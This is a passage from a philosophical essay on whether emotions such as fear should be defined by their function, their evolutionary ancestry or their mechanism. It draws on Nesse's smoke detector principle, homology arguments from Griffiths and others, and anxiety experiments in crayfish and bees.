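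Selection favours whatever gets more copies of an animal's genes into later generations, so "good for" here refers to that effect and not to the animal's health or happiness. Nesse points out in *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research* that some emotions have this effect even though they harm the animal. One of his examples is the drive to compete, which can help a young man win a mate but can also get him killed. In modern societies, young men die at about three times the rate of young women.

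### Programs that run other programs

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, give the most detailed theory of this kind. They think of the mind as a large collection of specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces, finding food and managing sleep. Programs that work well alone can still interfere with each other. For example, a tired man who fell asleep while a lion was stalking him would probably be killed. The mind therefore also needs programs that control the others, and in this theory these are the emotions. Al-Shawaf, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, in *Human Emotions*, call this the most important modern insight into the evolutionary functions of emotions.

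Cosmides and Tooby expect an emotion only for situations that recurred among our ancestors, with much the same structure each time and with cues they could detect. Mistakes in those situations must have had serious consequences, and the mind's separate programs must have been liable to conflict. Without that conflict, there would have been nothing to coordinate, and people would have stayed emotionally neutral.

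Their main example is the fear of being stalked. A woman is walking home alone at night and hears a rustle. A normally dormant detector combines the cues of darkness, solitude and noise to estimate whether she might be facing an ambush. She may also be hungry, so another process ranks the two situations and gives danger priority over food. A signal then goes out to the rest of her mind and body, where each program responds to it by its own rules.

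Her hearing becomes sharper for creaks and footsteps, and she needs less evidence to treat a sound as a threat. Hunger, thirst, pain and worries about tomorrow fade. She wonders where her baby is and who could help her. She sorts places into safe and dangerous. A tree she passes every day now looks like somewhere to hide, and she tries to remember where she last saw one she could climb. She may scream, or find that she can't make a sound. If there really is a lion, she works out from its gaze whether it has seen her, which may decide whether she freezes or bolts. Blood leaves her gut, and her heart speeds up or slows depending on whether she needs to run or keep still. If the lion attacks and she survives, the experience may change what frightens her for the rest of her life.

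Cosmides and Tooby sort these changes into ten groups and argue that the whole configuration, not any one of them, "defines the fear emotion state". On their view, someone in that state is afraid even if they sincerely deny it. They also suspect that the ordinary word "fear" covers several such configurations. This fits the case of SM, who panicked when she breathed carbon dioxide but not when she met snakes. Suffocation and predators are different problems, so selection could well have produced a separate program for each.

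The theory also offers an answer to the problem of grain, because the details that matter are those that selection favoured for helping to solve the adaptive problem. A racing heart is part of fear because it helped people to run. The physical damage from prolonged stress is not part of fear if, as Cosmides and Tooby think, it is probably a by-product of the system for fighting and fleeing.

### Sorting emotions by situation

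Nesse had published a similar view in 1990, in *Evolutionary explanations of emotions*. He described emotions as specialised states, shaped by natural selection, that increase fitness in specific situations. Cosmides and Tooby concentrate on how one program controls others, whereas Nesse starts from the situation and asks which changes in body, mind and behaviour would help somebody cope with it. He matched the subtypes of fear with different threats, happiness and sadness with good and bad prospects, and the social emotions, such as guilt, with the difficulties of exchanging favours.

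The problem of grain arises here too, because we can describe a situation, like a circuit, finely or coarsely. Robert Plutchik described situations very coarsely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed eight basic adaptations, including protection and reproduction, and held that all organisms have the corresponding emotions, though in more complex forms in humans. Cosmides and Tooby's example, the fear of being stalked at night, is far narrower.

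Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, took a position between these, proposing a general capacity for defensive arousal with subtypes of anxiety that protect against particular threats. Nesse later wrote that these subtypes are neither entirely separate nor all the same, because they have only partly diverged from a common precursor. If he is right, we cannot find out how many kinds of fear there are by counting kinds of danger.

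### When it pays to flee

Fear has to come on at the right times to be any use, and Nesse has calculated when those are. Suppose that fleeing costs a rabbit 200 calories, and that failing to flee from a fox costs it the equivalent of 20,000. (The calories stand in for lost offspring, which is what matters to selection.) Suppose also that a rabbit that flees always gets away. It then pays 200 calories whether or not there was a fox. A rabbit that stays pays nothing if there is no fox and 20,000 if there is one, so if *p* is the chance of a fox, staying costs *p* × 20,000 on average. Fleeing is cheaper when

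200 < *p* × 20,000, or *p* > 200 / 20,000 = 0.01.

The rabbit should therefore flee whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 per cent. In general, a defence is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds the loss from the defence divided by the loss it prevents. At exactly 1 per cent, fleeing and staying lead to the same expected loss. If the rabbit hears a hundred rustles, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a fox, it uses 20,000 calories by fleeing every time, and if it never flees it can expect one attack, which also loses it 20,000.

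The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gets the same threshold when the two costs are 100 and 10,000 calories. He named the principle after smoke detectors, whose frequent false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid missing a fire. The rule also explains why, in Cosmides and Tooby's example, we should usually avoid walking under a tree even if we are 98 per cent sure that it hides no predator. With the rabbit's costs, the remaining 2 per cent chance is twice the threshold.

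Nesse adds that 99 per cent of responses will then be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. The rabbit also flees from noises that are much more likely to be a fox. Suppose it flees from a hundred rustles with a 2 per cent chance of a fox and from a hundred louder crashes with a 50 per cent chance. On average, 52 of the 200 flights are from real foxes, so about three-quarters are false alarms. Most flights may still be unnecessary, but the share depends on which noises the rabbit hears.

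The threshold changes with the rabbit's circumstances:

| Case | Cost of fleeing | Harm that fleeing prevents | Flee if the chance of a fox is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original rabbit | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| Fleeing prevents only half the harm | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| An attack would do twice as much harm | 200 | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| The rabbit is starving, and leaving its food costs ten times as much | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% |

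Looking at a single decision in isolation can be misleading. A rabbit that runs from every rustle may escape the fox but starve a day later. In *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017) therefore let the best threshold for fleeing depend on the animal's energy reserves.

Bateson, Brilot and Nettle (2011), in *Anxiety*, argue that the threshold should depend on how vulnerable the individual is and how common threats are. The number of foxes in the area matters, although it does not appear in the table, because a rabbit cannot observe the chance of a fox directly. It has to judge from noises, and the chance that a fox made a given noise depends on how many foxes there are. If foxes make one in a thousand of the noises near a burrow, the rabbit should flee only from a sound that is about ten times as common among fox noises as among harmless ones.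 If they make one in a hundred, an ordinary rustle already reaches the 1 per cent threshold. The rabbit with more foxes around it should therefore be jumpier, even though the harm from each kind of mistake is the same for both rabbits. Sharper hearing would let both rabbits ignore more harmless noises without missing more foxes.

These sums apply to all-or-nothing responses. For responses that vary in strength, such as fever and pain, Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) includes a second rule from Nesse: the response should increase until the harm from the defence plus the harm it fails to prevent is as low as possible. The same reasoning would apply to how far a rabbit should run.

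These calculations apply to any system that has to act on uncertain signs of danger when a miss is worse than a false alarm, whether or not the system has a brain or ancestors. Nesse applies them to vomiting and coughing, and Johnson (2013) treats real smoke alarms as an example of a general principle of engineering. Manufacturers make the alarms sensitive enough to go off when somebody burns toast, because a less sensitive alarm might miss a fire.

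Nobody thinks a smoke alarm is afraid, so a good threshold is not enough for fear. Cosmides and Tooby can say that the alarm has no other programs to coordinate, but a spacecraft does. When their computers detect a serious fault, many spacecraft enter a "safe mode" in which they switch off their instruments, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions from Earth. Like the woman in the dark, the spacecraft coordinates many parts in response to a recognisable kind of danger, but it has no ancestors that survived by doing so. Whether its safe mode could count as fear depends on whether "good for" refers to the present or the past.

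### Useful now, or useful once

Defining fear as whatever now protects an animal from danger is a poor way to classify animals if we want to predict how they will respond. By this definition, rabbits on an island without foxes no longer have fear, even though they still bolt from shadows and their brains and hearts respond just as they would on the mainland. If somebody released foxes there, the rabbits would have fear again at once, although nothing in them had changed. The definition separates the island rabbits from mainland rabbits, but a drug that calms the mainland rabbits should calm the island ones too.

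False alarms are another difficulty. If each episode of fear had to be useful, a rabbit that ran from a harmless rustle would not be afraid. Someone who defines fear by its present usefulness therefore has to mean that it is useful on average, and say for which animals, in which places and over how long, because whether the rabbit counts as afraid will depend on those choices.

The definition does have the advantage of being testable by observation. Past selection is much harder to establish. Psychological traits leave no fossils, and Tinbergen warned that we cannot safely infer past selection from present usefulness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Darwin's example of the gaps between the bones of a newborn mammal's skull, which make birth easier. Young birds and reptiles have the same gaps even though they hatch from eggs, so the gaps probably did not evolve to help with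 birth.

Suppose instead that fear is the state that selection favoured because it protected an animal's ancestors from danger. On this definition, the island rabbits are still afraid, and so is a man who panics in a safe lift. We can also say that his fear is misplaced, or that the system producing it is defective, like a diseased heart.

Cosmides and Tooby need this second reading. They say that emotion programs keep their structure "regardless of their consequences in the present" because those programs fit the world of our ancestors. Sexual jealousy, for instance, prepares people for violence to the extent that infidelity used to lead to violence, even where attacking a rival now leads to prison. If a state had to be useful now to count as jealousy, the cases they want to explain would not count.

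Nesse's wording is less clear because his 1990 definition mentions both the selection that shaped emotions and the fitness they bring. But his work on anxiety requires defining emotions by past selection. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, he says that anxiety disorders result when the systems that regulate anxiety fail, and that normal mechanisms also produce much harmful anxiety. Neither claim makes sense if anxiety has to be useful now to count as anxiety.

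The present reading suits researchers who want to know what an emotion does for an animal today. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* mentions a proposal by Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland to rename Tinbergen's survival value "current utility". The name is sensible for something researchers measure, but using it doesn't commit them to saying that an emotion disappears when its utility does. The smoke-detector calculation works on either reading, because researchers can use the harm from false alarms and missed threats today to find the best threshold now, or the harm in ancestral environments to find the threshold that selection probably favoured.

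The past reading is the better definition, but it makes evolutionary history part of what fear is. A mutation might have first linked a sharper ear, a faster heart and a readiness to run into one coordinated response in a single animal. Selection would not yet have favoured that response, so by this definition the animal would not have been afraid, even though it fled just as its descendants would. Evolution is gradual, so there may have been no such first animal, only a long series of small changes to earlier defences. But gradual change does not explain why the early members of the series should have had less fear than later ones whose brains worked in the same way.

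A compromise is to count only recent selection, the kind that keeps a trait from deteriorating. This delays the problem with defining fear by its present usefulness but doesn't solve it. The island rabbits would still count as having fear for some generations, but not after selection had stopped maintaining the response, even if they still bolted from shadows.

The relevant history is one of selection, and different species need not share it. Predators hunted the ancestors of both octopuses and rabbits, so the two lineages could have evolved fear separately. The spacecraft has no such history unless we also count engineers keeping the designs that worked, or some other process, such as training, that keeps what succeeds.

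A rabbit's present mechanism would in principle be enough to predict when it bolts, as with the woman bitten by a dog, so we can ask what its evolutionary history adds. Cosmides and Tooby can answer that nobody knows the whole mechanism, and that researchers can use an ancestral problem to work out what to look for. That is a good reason to study past selection, but past selection could help us find fear without being part of it. History is more plausibly needed to say that a mechanism is broken, since a full description of what it does now may not include what it is supposed to do.

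### Emotions as styles of music

Although Nesse thinks that selection shaped the emotions, he warns against picturing them as the parts of a machine. An engineer usually gives each part a definite boundary and a specific job. But most parts of a body do several jobs, and many jobs, such as fighting infection, involve many parts. Even scientists who would never say that somebody designed organisms can treat them as if somebody had, a habit Nesse calls "tacit creationism". He thinks this habit has led emotion researchers into a long and futile search for the correct number of emotions, with proposals of two, four, six, seven, eight and thirteen.

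He expects evolution to produce many overlapping states, each with several functions. He compares them to blues, jazz and rock and roll, which developed from one another and still influence one another. People can name clear examples of each style, but experts argue over the cases in between.

Nesse cites Cosmides and Tooby with approval for asking how emotions came to exist, but their account is awkward for him because it treats emotions much like parts of a machine. They compare specialised mental programs to corkscrews and cups, and describe emotions as "snapping" other programs into the right configuration. This is close to Nesse's own example of how people think about machines, a car whose "eco-mode" makes the same adjustments together every time. Emotions are often less orderly. People can show bodily signs of an emotion without feeling it. Depression after a bereavement tends to bring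 crying and a wish for company, while depression after a failure tends to bring guilt, pessimism and tiredness. Nesse suggests that selection may have produced this flexibility, but says the idea needs more work.

If he is right, we cannot define fear simply as the state whose function is to help an animal escape danger. Fear may also serve to warn relatives and bring help, and it shares the function of keeping animals away from harm with pain and disgust.

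People who sort emotions by adaptive problem can reply that one problem may require many functions. Surviving an ambush involves hearing the predator, choosing where to run and perhaps calling for help, so we should expect fear to do all three. Nesse accepts something like this, since he also uses situations to distinguish emotions. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as one situation. Cosmides and Tooby reasonably answer that it is a cluster of conditions that tended to occur together, as darkness, cover and ambush did. Whether such a cluster existed is a matter of fact, even if our evidence about it is poor. But clusters can overlap. A man with a knife is both a predator and a rival, and somebody facing him may be in a state that is partly fear and partly anger.

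Another reply is to accept the overlap. Musical styles have vague boundaries, but if we know that a band plays blues, we still know a good deal about what we will hear. Someone who gives this reply must give up on an exact list of emotions and admit that some questions of the form "Is this fear?" have no answer.

Dividing emotions more finely, with one fear for heights, another for snakes and another for suffocation, would remove some of the overlap, but it would also hide whatever these fears have all retained from their common precursor. With finer divisions, we could infer less about one fear from findings about another.

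Cosmides and Tooby would also point out that they treat each proposed program as a hypothesis. They reconstruct the ancestral situation, work out what a well-designed response would require, and run experiments to see whether people respond that way. This is the best answer to the charge of tacit creationism, provided researchers make the prediction before they see the results. If they call a coordinated response good design and an uncoordinated one flexible design, no experiment could count against their hypothesis.

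Classifying emotions by the adaptive problem they solve supports only some kinds of prediction, even when the classification succeeds. If rabbits and octopuses both have fear in this sense, we can expect both to have many false alarms, because missing a predator is worse than fleeing from nothing. We can also expect both to take more risks when they are starving, because going without food is then more dangerous. But the classification gives us no reason to expect the same drug to calm both, since the two species may have evolved different chemistry for dealing with the same problem.

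## Defining an emotion by its ancestry

A drug that calms frightened rats has a fair chance of calming frightened people, because rats and people inherited much of the same brain chemistry. For a category of fear that supports such predictions, we could include two animals only when they inherited the state from a common ancestor. Human fear and rabbit fear would then be the same emotion, just as an arm and a flipper are the same limb, but an octopus could at best have something that resembles fear.

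The argument for this view is that biologists sort the parts of animals by homology, and psychological traits are biological traits, so psychologists should sort emotions by homology too. The philosopher Paul Griffiths did much to develop it. Griffiths (1994) asked whether traits could be classified as cladistics classifies species, by descent, with each group containing an ancestor and all its descendants. Many philosophers thought that biologists classify traits by function, and he considered a compromise in which classification by function and classification by descent each had its own level of explanation. He rejected the compromise in favour of descent. In a later reply to critics, Griffiths gives the example of the carpals, bones in the limbs of four-limbed animals. A bone is a carpal because it derives from a particular part of an ancestral limb, whatever it does now.

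Griffiths applied the argument to emotions in a 1997 book, and Mohan Matthen made a similar case about fear the following year. Darwin had suggested long before that fear, courage and shame are homologous in humans and other animals, as Ereshefsky (2007) points out in *Psychological categories as homologies*. Ereshefsky's contribution was to show that ethologists have working methods for testing such claims.

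### Deep and shallow similarities

Griffiths recommends homology for the inferences it allows. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, he points out that a category can be a natural kind for one science and useless for another. The category "domestic pets" is useless to an anatomist but might help someone studying domestication. Psychologists study the mechanisms that produce behaviour, so they need categories whose members have similar mechanisms.

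Griffiths argues that homologous traits usually work in similar ways, and that analogous ones often don't. Danger means something different to a chimpanzee than to a person, but he expects the two species to process information about it in very similar ways, with very similar brain structures. If rats and octopuses evolved fear separately, we can expect both to avoid danger, but the closer we look at how they do it, the more differences we should find. Griffiths calls similarities due to ancestry "deep" and those due to function "shallow".

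The reason is that the two kinds of similarity arise differently. Selection favours any mechanism that solves an animal's problem, so it doesn't tend to produce the same circuit twice. Offspring, by contrast, inherit the whole mechanism, including details that make no difference to how well it works, and later selection changes only some of those details. Ereshefsky uses wings to show what ancestry adds to an explanation. The demands of flight don't explain why birds have one pair of wings and many insects have two. Bird wings derive from one pair of dinosaur forelimbs, whereas insect wings, on the account he follows, derive from the gills of crustaceans, which had many segments.

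Facial expressions offer a test of the claim. A chimpanzee's threat display looks very different from an angry human face, but Griffiths says the two are homologous when researchers work out which muscles move and in what order. The University of Vermont's *Griffiths Chapter 3*, a set of notes on his 1997 book, summarises related evidence that people from distant cultures recognise many of the same expressions and that infants born blind produce them. Griffiths also argued that most expressions are arbitrary, like the different words for a screwdriver in different languages. If nothing about sadness makes one facial expression more suitable than another, inheritance is a good explanation of why so many people share the same one.

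That last argument is weaker for expressions that once had a practical use. Baring the teeth prepares an animal to bite, so two species could have evolved it independently. The match in muscles and timing is better evidence of shared ancestry, because there are many ways to bare the teeth.

However, the faces are better evidence about displays than about emotions. According to the Vermont notes, the same expression can have different functions in humans and other primates. Griffiths thinks the neural mechanisms controlling these movements are almost certainly homologous too, but a mechanism that moves the face need not be the one that makes someone angry. People can scowl to frighten a child without being angry.

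Evidence from the brain is more direct. Griffiths points out that Joseph LeDoux's account of how the human brain processes fear rests largely on work with rats. Inference from common ancestry has succeeded for the defensive circuit, but LeDoux now denies that this circuit amounts to fear.

Homologous traits can also depend on quite different body parts or developmental processes. Ereshefsky describes grasshoppers whose songs are homologous even though one species rubs its forewings with its legs and another rubs its legs with its mandibles. Human and chicken digits are homologous too, but the processes that form them are not. Ereshefsky considers this flexibility an advantage. Philosophers have long asked how two creatures with different brains can have the same mental state, and he answers that the state is the same if it has the same phylogeny. Development then explains the differences,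 such as why rhesus monkeys express fear differently depending on the company they grew up in.

But if descendants can keep a trait while replacing the mechanism that produces it, homology doesn't guarantee the deep similarities that made Griffiths recommend it. He claimed only that inferences from homology are more reliable than inferences from analogy, which is probably true of most traits. The exceptions are still a problem, such as the rabbits from the first section whose descendants gradually acquired quite different circuits. Descent puts those descendants in the same category as today's rabbits, but findings about the circuits of one group would not carry over to the other.

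A functional category is also somewhat less shallow than the argument suggests, since defining fear by its function still supports the last section's predictions about false alarms and hungry animals. Griffiths accepts that such categories may appear in useful generalisations about ecology. He claims that they are the wrong categories for psychology and neuroscience, which depends on those sciences being mainly concerned with mechanisms.

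### Kneecaps and patellas

The first premise, that biologists sort traits by homology, is also disputed. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander argued that most biological categories can be defined only by function. She thought that only selected-effect function could explain why a malformed heart still counts as a heart.

Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, called this claim "utterly false". Comparative anatomy textbooks describe many bones, nerves and ligaments that anatomists identify without knowing their function. The word "kneecap" describes a function, covering a joint, but "patella" names a particular bone, which may no longer cover the knee in species where it has shrunk. Vertebrate kidneys have similar functions in every species, but anatomists can identify them by their connections and embryonic origin. Even in a severely deformed heart, the muscle is recognisable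 under the microscope because distinctive electrical junctions join its cells.

A definition based on homology can include defective cases without referring to purpose. On this view, a man who panics in a safe lift is afraid because his state comes from a system he shares with other people by descent. But calling that system defective requires an account of purpose, which homology does not provide. Amundson and Lauder accept that selected-effect function provides it.

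They also point out how hard it is to establish which effect selection favoured. In 1985 Kingsolver and Koehl tested models of insects with very short wings. The wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped to warm the body. Insect wings may therefore have evolved first for warmth and become useful for flight only once they had grown past a certain size. Even if this is right, nobody can say when their selected-effect function changed. Genes also affect several traits at once, so selection for endurance in lizards might enlarge their hearts and change how many eggs they lay. A biologist who later found larger hearts could easily mistake a side effect for the thing selected.

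Emotions raise the same problem, since past selection on them is at least as hard to reconstruct. Griffiths's *Evo Devo meets the mind* discusses arguments that homology takes less evidence to establish than adaptive function does. Ethologists can often test for homology without fossils. Ereshefsky describes two species of *Tilapia*, a kind of fish, that wag their tails differently during courtship, yet biologists treat the movements as homologous because they come at the same point in the ritual. Biologists can also look for features so distinctive that they are unlikely to have evolved twice, or for intermediate forms that connect two behaviours. Ereshefsky suggests using the same methods for fear. Episodes of fear that look different might be homologous because they occupy the same place in a larger pattern of behaviour.

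Although their opening suggests a stronger view, Amundson and Lauder agree that biologists also use functional categories, such as gut, eye, wing and, across distantly related animals, heart. These categories group organs that evolved separately to do similar work. They even say that selected-effect function is the usual concept in ethology, which includes much of the study of animal emotion. So the premise holds for bones and ligaments, but "fear" may be more like "eye" than like "patella". A philosopher who wants to define fear by ancestry has to show that it belongs with the patella, and the importance of homology in anatomy does not show this.

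Neander raised a more basic objection in 2002 and developed it with Rosenberg in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?* (2009). Biologists commonly define homology as sameness due to common descent. Rosenberg and Neander argue that common descent cannot be what makes two traits the same. If it were, every organ would be the same as every other, since all living things have a common ancestor. Biologists therefore have to specify a trait before they can ask whether two species inherited it.

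The arrangement of the bones in the vertebrate forelimb may be enough to identify them. Rosenberg and Neander think that a famous, harder case also requires function. Two tiny bones in a mammal's ear are homologous to bones in the jaw hinge of reptiles, and those are homologous to the arches that support the gills of fish. The three sets look different and do different things. Biologists connected them partly through intermediate animals such as *Morganucodon*, an early mammal in which the same bones served both the jaw and the ear. Evidence from embryos also supports the connection, but Rosenberg and Neander ask what makes the structures in two embryos the same in the first place.

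The ear bones show only that biologists use function as evidence of homology, and that doesn't make function part of what homology is, any more than a fossil is part of the family relationship it reveals. The point about specifying the trait is more damaging. Suppose anger diverged from the same general defensive response as Marks and Nesse's subtypes of anxiety. Human fear would then be most closely related to rat fear, more distantly to rat anger, and more distantly still to whatever came before both. The family tree shows how these groups nest inside one another, but not which of them to call fear.

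In *Angry Rats and Scaredy Cats*, Wiegman (2016) encountered a practical version of this problem when he compared two rival proposals about which animal state is homologous to human anger. We cannot directly observe the boundary between anger and fear. When a cornered cat strikes at a dog, for example, either label seems possible, so researchers have to decide what belongs to each state before tracing its descent.

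### From submission to shame

Griffiths applied homology mainly to basic emotions, the fast, largely automatic responses we share with other animals. He separated these from complex emotions, which depend more on thought. In one of his examples, a woman's guilt affects which demands she resists and which she concedes during a long negotiation with her husband and their lawyers. A burst of sadness or fear would end too soon to do this. He thought complex emotions resemble basic ones mainly in function, which is part of his argument that the word "emotion" covers several natural kinds.

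In 2010 the philosopher Jason Clark used homology to argue against such a sharp division. His main example was shame, which many theorists treat as a complex emotion because it seems to require understanding rules and other people's opinions. Clark traced it to a response that mammals use to signal submission to a more powerful animal. The weaker animal looks away, shrinks its body, bends its knees and tries to hide. Sometimes the mere presence of a higher-ranking animal triggers this response.

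Ashamed people behave in much the same way. The judo competitors who slumped and narrowed their chests after losing, including those blind from birth, fit this account well. Clark also cites studies in which the threat of being judged badly by others raised stress hormones and triggered the kind of immune response that follows an injury. Similar changes occur in animals that lose a contest for rank. But people also feel shame when they lose prestige or break a rule, and showing it can help them regain others' trust.

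The display doesn't always help. Someone who has lost face at work is in little danger of being attacked, and looking weak may only lower his standing further. Clark suggests that in such cases the display is a leftover from the older response. These cases are useful evidence, because a feature that persists where it does harm is easier to explain by inheritance than by its present function.

Clark described two ways in which the old and new forms might be related. Shame could be a single trait that our ancestors already had, which evolution later extended to new situations. Or it could be a case of serial homology, the relation between repeated parts of one body, such as an arm and a leg. The old response would then have been copied within our lineage, and the copy adapted to more complex uses. A test that Ereshefsky takes from the biologist Colin Patterson could help decide between these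 proposals. Under this test, two traits that occur together in one organism are not versions of a single trait. If people have both a simple submission response and a separate mechanism for shame, that would rule out the first proposal but not the second.

Either way, the line between basic and complex emotions would no longer mark the limit of homology. Griffiths could keep his method, and even some distinction between two kinds of mechanism, but he could not assume that complex emotions only superficially resemble basic ones. But the evidence so far is limited. Stress hormones also rise in response to other threats, though Clark cites some evidence that parts of the response are specific to shame. Shame also has an unusually clear display, while the woman in the negotiation may show no outward sign of guilt. To connect her guilt with a basic emotion, researchers would have to find its counterpart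 in other animals.

Clark's account also shows how much an emotion can change while remaining homologous. A monkey cringes before a rival who may bite it, whereas a man can sit alone and feel ashamed of a lie he told ten years ago. Even if both states have the same origin, we may want to call only the man's state shame.

### Anxious crayfish and optimistic bees

Crayfish and bumblebees are a harder test than monkeys because their lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Nobody knows whether our last common ancestor had anything like a mood. If these animals have emotions, they may have evolved them separately.

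In 2014, Pascal Fossat and colleagues published an experiment on anxiety in crayfish. They adapted the plus-shaped maze used to test anxiety in rodents, placing it under water with two arms lit and two dark. Crayfish prefer the dark, but undisturbed animals explored the lit arms as well. Crayfish stressed with an electric field avoided the light even after the stress had ended, and had more serotonin in their brains. The team then injected some animals with serotonin, chlordiazepoxide (an anxiety drug in the same family as Valium), or both.

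| Treatment | Behaviour in the maze |
|---|---|
| No stress | Explored both lit and dark arms |
| Stress | Avoided the lit arms |
| Stress, then chlordiazepoxide | No longer avoided them |
| Serotonin without stress | Avoided the lit arms |
| Serotonin and chlordiazepoxide without stress | No longer avoided them |

The injections show that serotonin can cause the avoidance. The rise in serotonin after stress could not show this alone, because it might have been a side effect. The behaviour also outlasts its cause and affects what the animal does in a new place, two features that Ralph Adolphs expects of an emotion. It is less clear that "anxiety" is the right name, because a shock may simply make a crayfish more sensitive to anything unpleasant, including light.

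In 2016 Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka reported something like optimism in bumblebees. They taught bees that one cue led to sugar water and another to plain water, then showed them ambiguous cues in between. Bees that received a drop of 60 per cent sugar solution just before the test approached the ambiguous cues more readily, as if they expected a reward. In a second experiment, the researchers briefly trapped bees to imitate a predator's attack, and those that had drunk the sugar went back to foraging sooner. Both effects disappeared when the researchers treated bees with fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine. Further experiments indicated that the sugar had not simply made the bees more inclined to explore.

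A bee that has just found sugar might expect more without being in a good mood. That expectation would explain the first result well. It explains less convincingly why the bees recovered sooner from an attack, although a stronger expectation of food could also have made them return to the feeder sooner. Together, the two results make a general change of state more plausible than either does alone.

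Even if an anxious person and a stressed crayfish respond to the same drug, they may have inherited only the chemistry it acts on, and not the same emotion. Serotonin and dopamine carry signals in the nervous systems of vertebrates, insects and crustaceans, so their common ancestor probably used them too. Different lineages could then have evolved different states that depend on these chemicals and therefore respond to the same drugs.

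In Ereshefsky's example, the gene *Pax-6* starts the development of eyes in both mammals and flies. The two versions of the gene are homologous, but he does not count the eyes as homologous. A homologous chemical can likewise take part in states that are not homologous. Serotonin has many roles even within one species. Most of the serotonin in a human body is in the gut, and serotonin is also among the hormones and transmitters that Clark connects with dominance and submission. We therefore learn little about a crayfish's emotions from finding serotonin in its brain until we know what the serotonin does there.

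Still, the crayfish result shows that homology can support a prediction about an emotion even when the emotion itself is not homologous. The ancestry of the receptors matters most for predicting a drug's effects.

To find out whether anxiety itself is that old, biologists would have to look at many more animals. According to the Vermont notes, if an ancestor had a trait, we should expect to find some version of it in its other descendants too. Similar states in many kinds of worm, mollusc and arthropod would support a single origin, while a few scattered cases would suggest several origins, though lineages can also lose traits. Fossat and his colleagues suggested that evolution had conserved several of the mechanisms underlying anxiety. This claim is more cautious than saying that crayfish inherited anxiety itself, and it fits their experiment better.

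### Ancestry as evidence and ancestry as definition

A vet who wants to know whether a rabbit is frightened can reason from its relatives. Rats and people have similar defensive circuits, and rabbits share their ancestors, so the rabbit probably has such a circuit too. This uses ancestry as evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. If the vet found that the rabbit had no such circuit, she would trust that finding over the inference from its ancestry.

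Common ancestry gives us a reason to expect a similar state, but the lack of it is not an equally strong reason to expect a different one. Without common ancestry, we have to rely more on evidence from the animal itself, so an experiment such as Fossat's can matter more for a crayfish than a similar experiment would for a rat.

If ancestry is instead part of the definition, an animal with the wrong ancestry cannot have the emotion, whatever its present state. Whether a crayfish is anxious would depend on what happened in an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Researchers could find out how the crayfish behaves, what its neurons do and which drugs calm it, and still not know whether it was anxious.

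Descent from fear does not seem to be enough to make a state fear. Mammalian ear bones derive from jaw bones, but mammals use them for hearing, not chewing. Suppose that some rabbits lived without predators for millions of years, and that bolting from a fox gradually turned into a chase during courtship. Their excitement during the chase would be homologous to fear, but we would have little reason to expect them to seek safety or to avoid places where it had happened before. A supporter of the definition could add that the state must have kept its old function, but then ancestry alone would no longer define fear.

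Common descent is probably not necessary either. In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, Figdor wants psychologists to treat cognitive abilities as evolutionary characters. One of her examples is the praying mantis's stereopsis, the use of both eyes to judge distance. Mantises and humans probably evolved it separately, so someone tracing its history should count two abilities. But the mantis's ancestry is no reason to deny that it can judge how far away a fly is.

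A defender of the ancestry view could reply that we should not test a scientific definition with imaginary rabbits. Amundson and Lauder accept a similar reply on behalf of selected-effect function. Philosophers had objected that a lion created in an instant would have a heart with no function, but no such lion exists, and a biological theory does not have to cover one. On this view, a good scientific definition states what current science has discovered about the nature of a thing. Their example is gold, which is the element with atomic number 79 whether or not people in the past knew it.

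This reply works against the imaginary rabbits, but the example of gold also counts against the ancestry view. Gold's atomic number explains how it behaves now. Most gold formed in violent stellar events, but the tiny amounts that physicists have made from other metals are gold too. Ancestry is more like gold's origin than its atomic number. It explains how an animal came to have its present mechanism, and the mechanism explains what the animal does. If a state in a crayfish worked just like human anxiety, its separate origin would be a remarkable fact about evolution, but it would not change how we should expect the crayfish to behave.

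Ancestry does define a trait for some purposes. Anatomists who study how jaw bones became ear bones need a category that follows the same bones through every change of use, and a historian of fear would need a similar one. Even then, it is not obvious what should count as descent. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, base cognitive categories on homology but explain sameness through development, so that an organism's continuing interaction with its environment matters as well as its brain. Ereshefsky reports a list of ways to inherit behaviour that includes genes, imitation and other social learning. If learning from others counts, a young monkey inherits part of its fear of snakes from the adults it watches, and one could even ask whether a language model inherits something by copying from human text. A family tree cannot settle which kinds of copying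 count, because we must decide that before we can draw the tree.

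## The case that no single explanation defines an emotion

People have to say which states are fear before they can trace its ancestry, look for its circuits or work out what it is good for. They could therefore recognise fear before they had answered any of Tinbergen's questions, and perhaps none of the answers defines it.

### Description before explanation

Tinbergen thought the study of behaviour had to begin with description. Taborsky quotes his warning that "contempt for simple observation is a lethal trait in any science". Somebody had to watch gulls removing broken eggshells from their nests before anyone could ask how the gulls do it or what they gain from it. Tinbergen's four questions were then all about the same behaviour, which an observer could recognise without knowing the answer to any of them.

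The argument is that we can ask Tinbergen's four questions about the same state, such as fear, only if we can already recognise that state. What makes it fear must then be whatever we recognised it by, not a mechanism or ancestry we discovered later. Tinbergen's remark that his division was "pragmatic rather than logical" slightly supports this. He was dividing up the work of research, so we have no particular reason to expect the definition of a behaviour to fall within one of the four parts, though we have no reason to rule it out either.

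The argument's weak point is the step from how we recognise a thing to what it is. People long recognised water as the clear liquid that falls as rain and fills rivers. Chemists then discovered that it is H₂O, which let them correct this description. Ice and steam turned out to be water, while some clear liquids did not. Scarantino (2012), in *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, uses water as a model of a natural kind. Similarly, "the state that makes animals run from danger" might only roughly identify fear until research shows what fear is.

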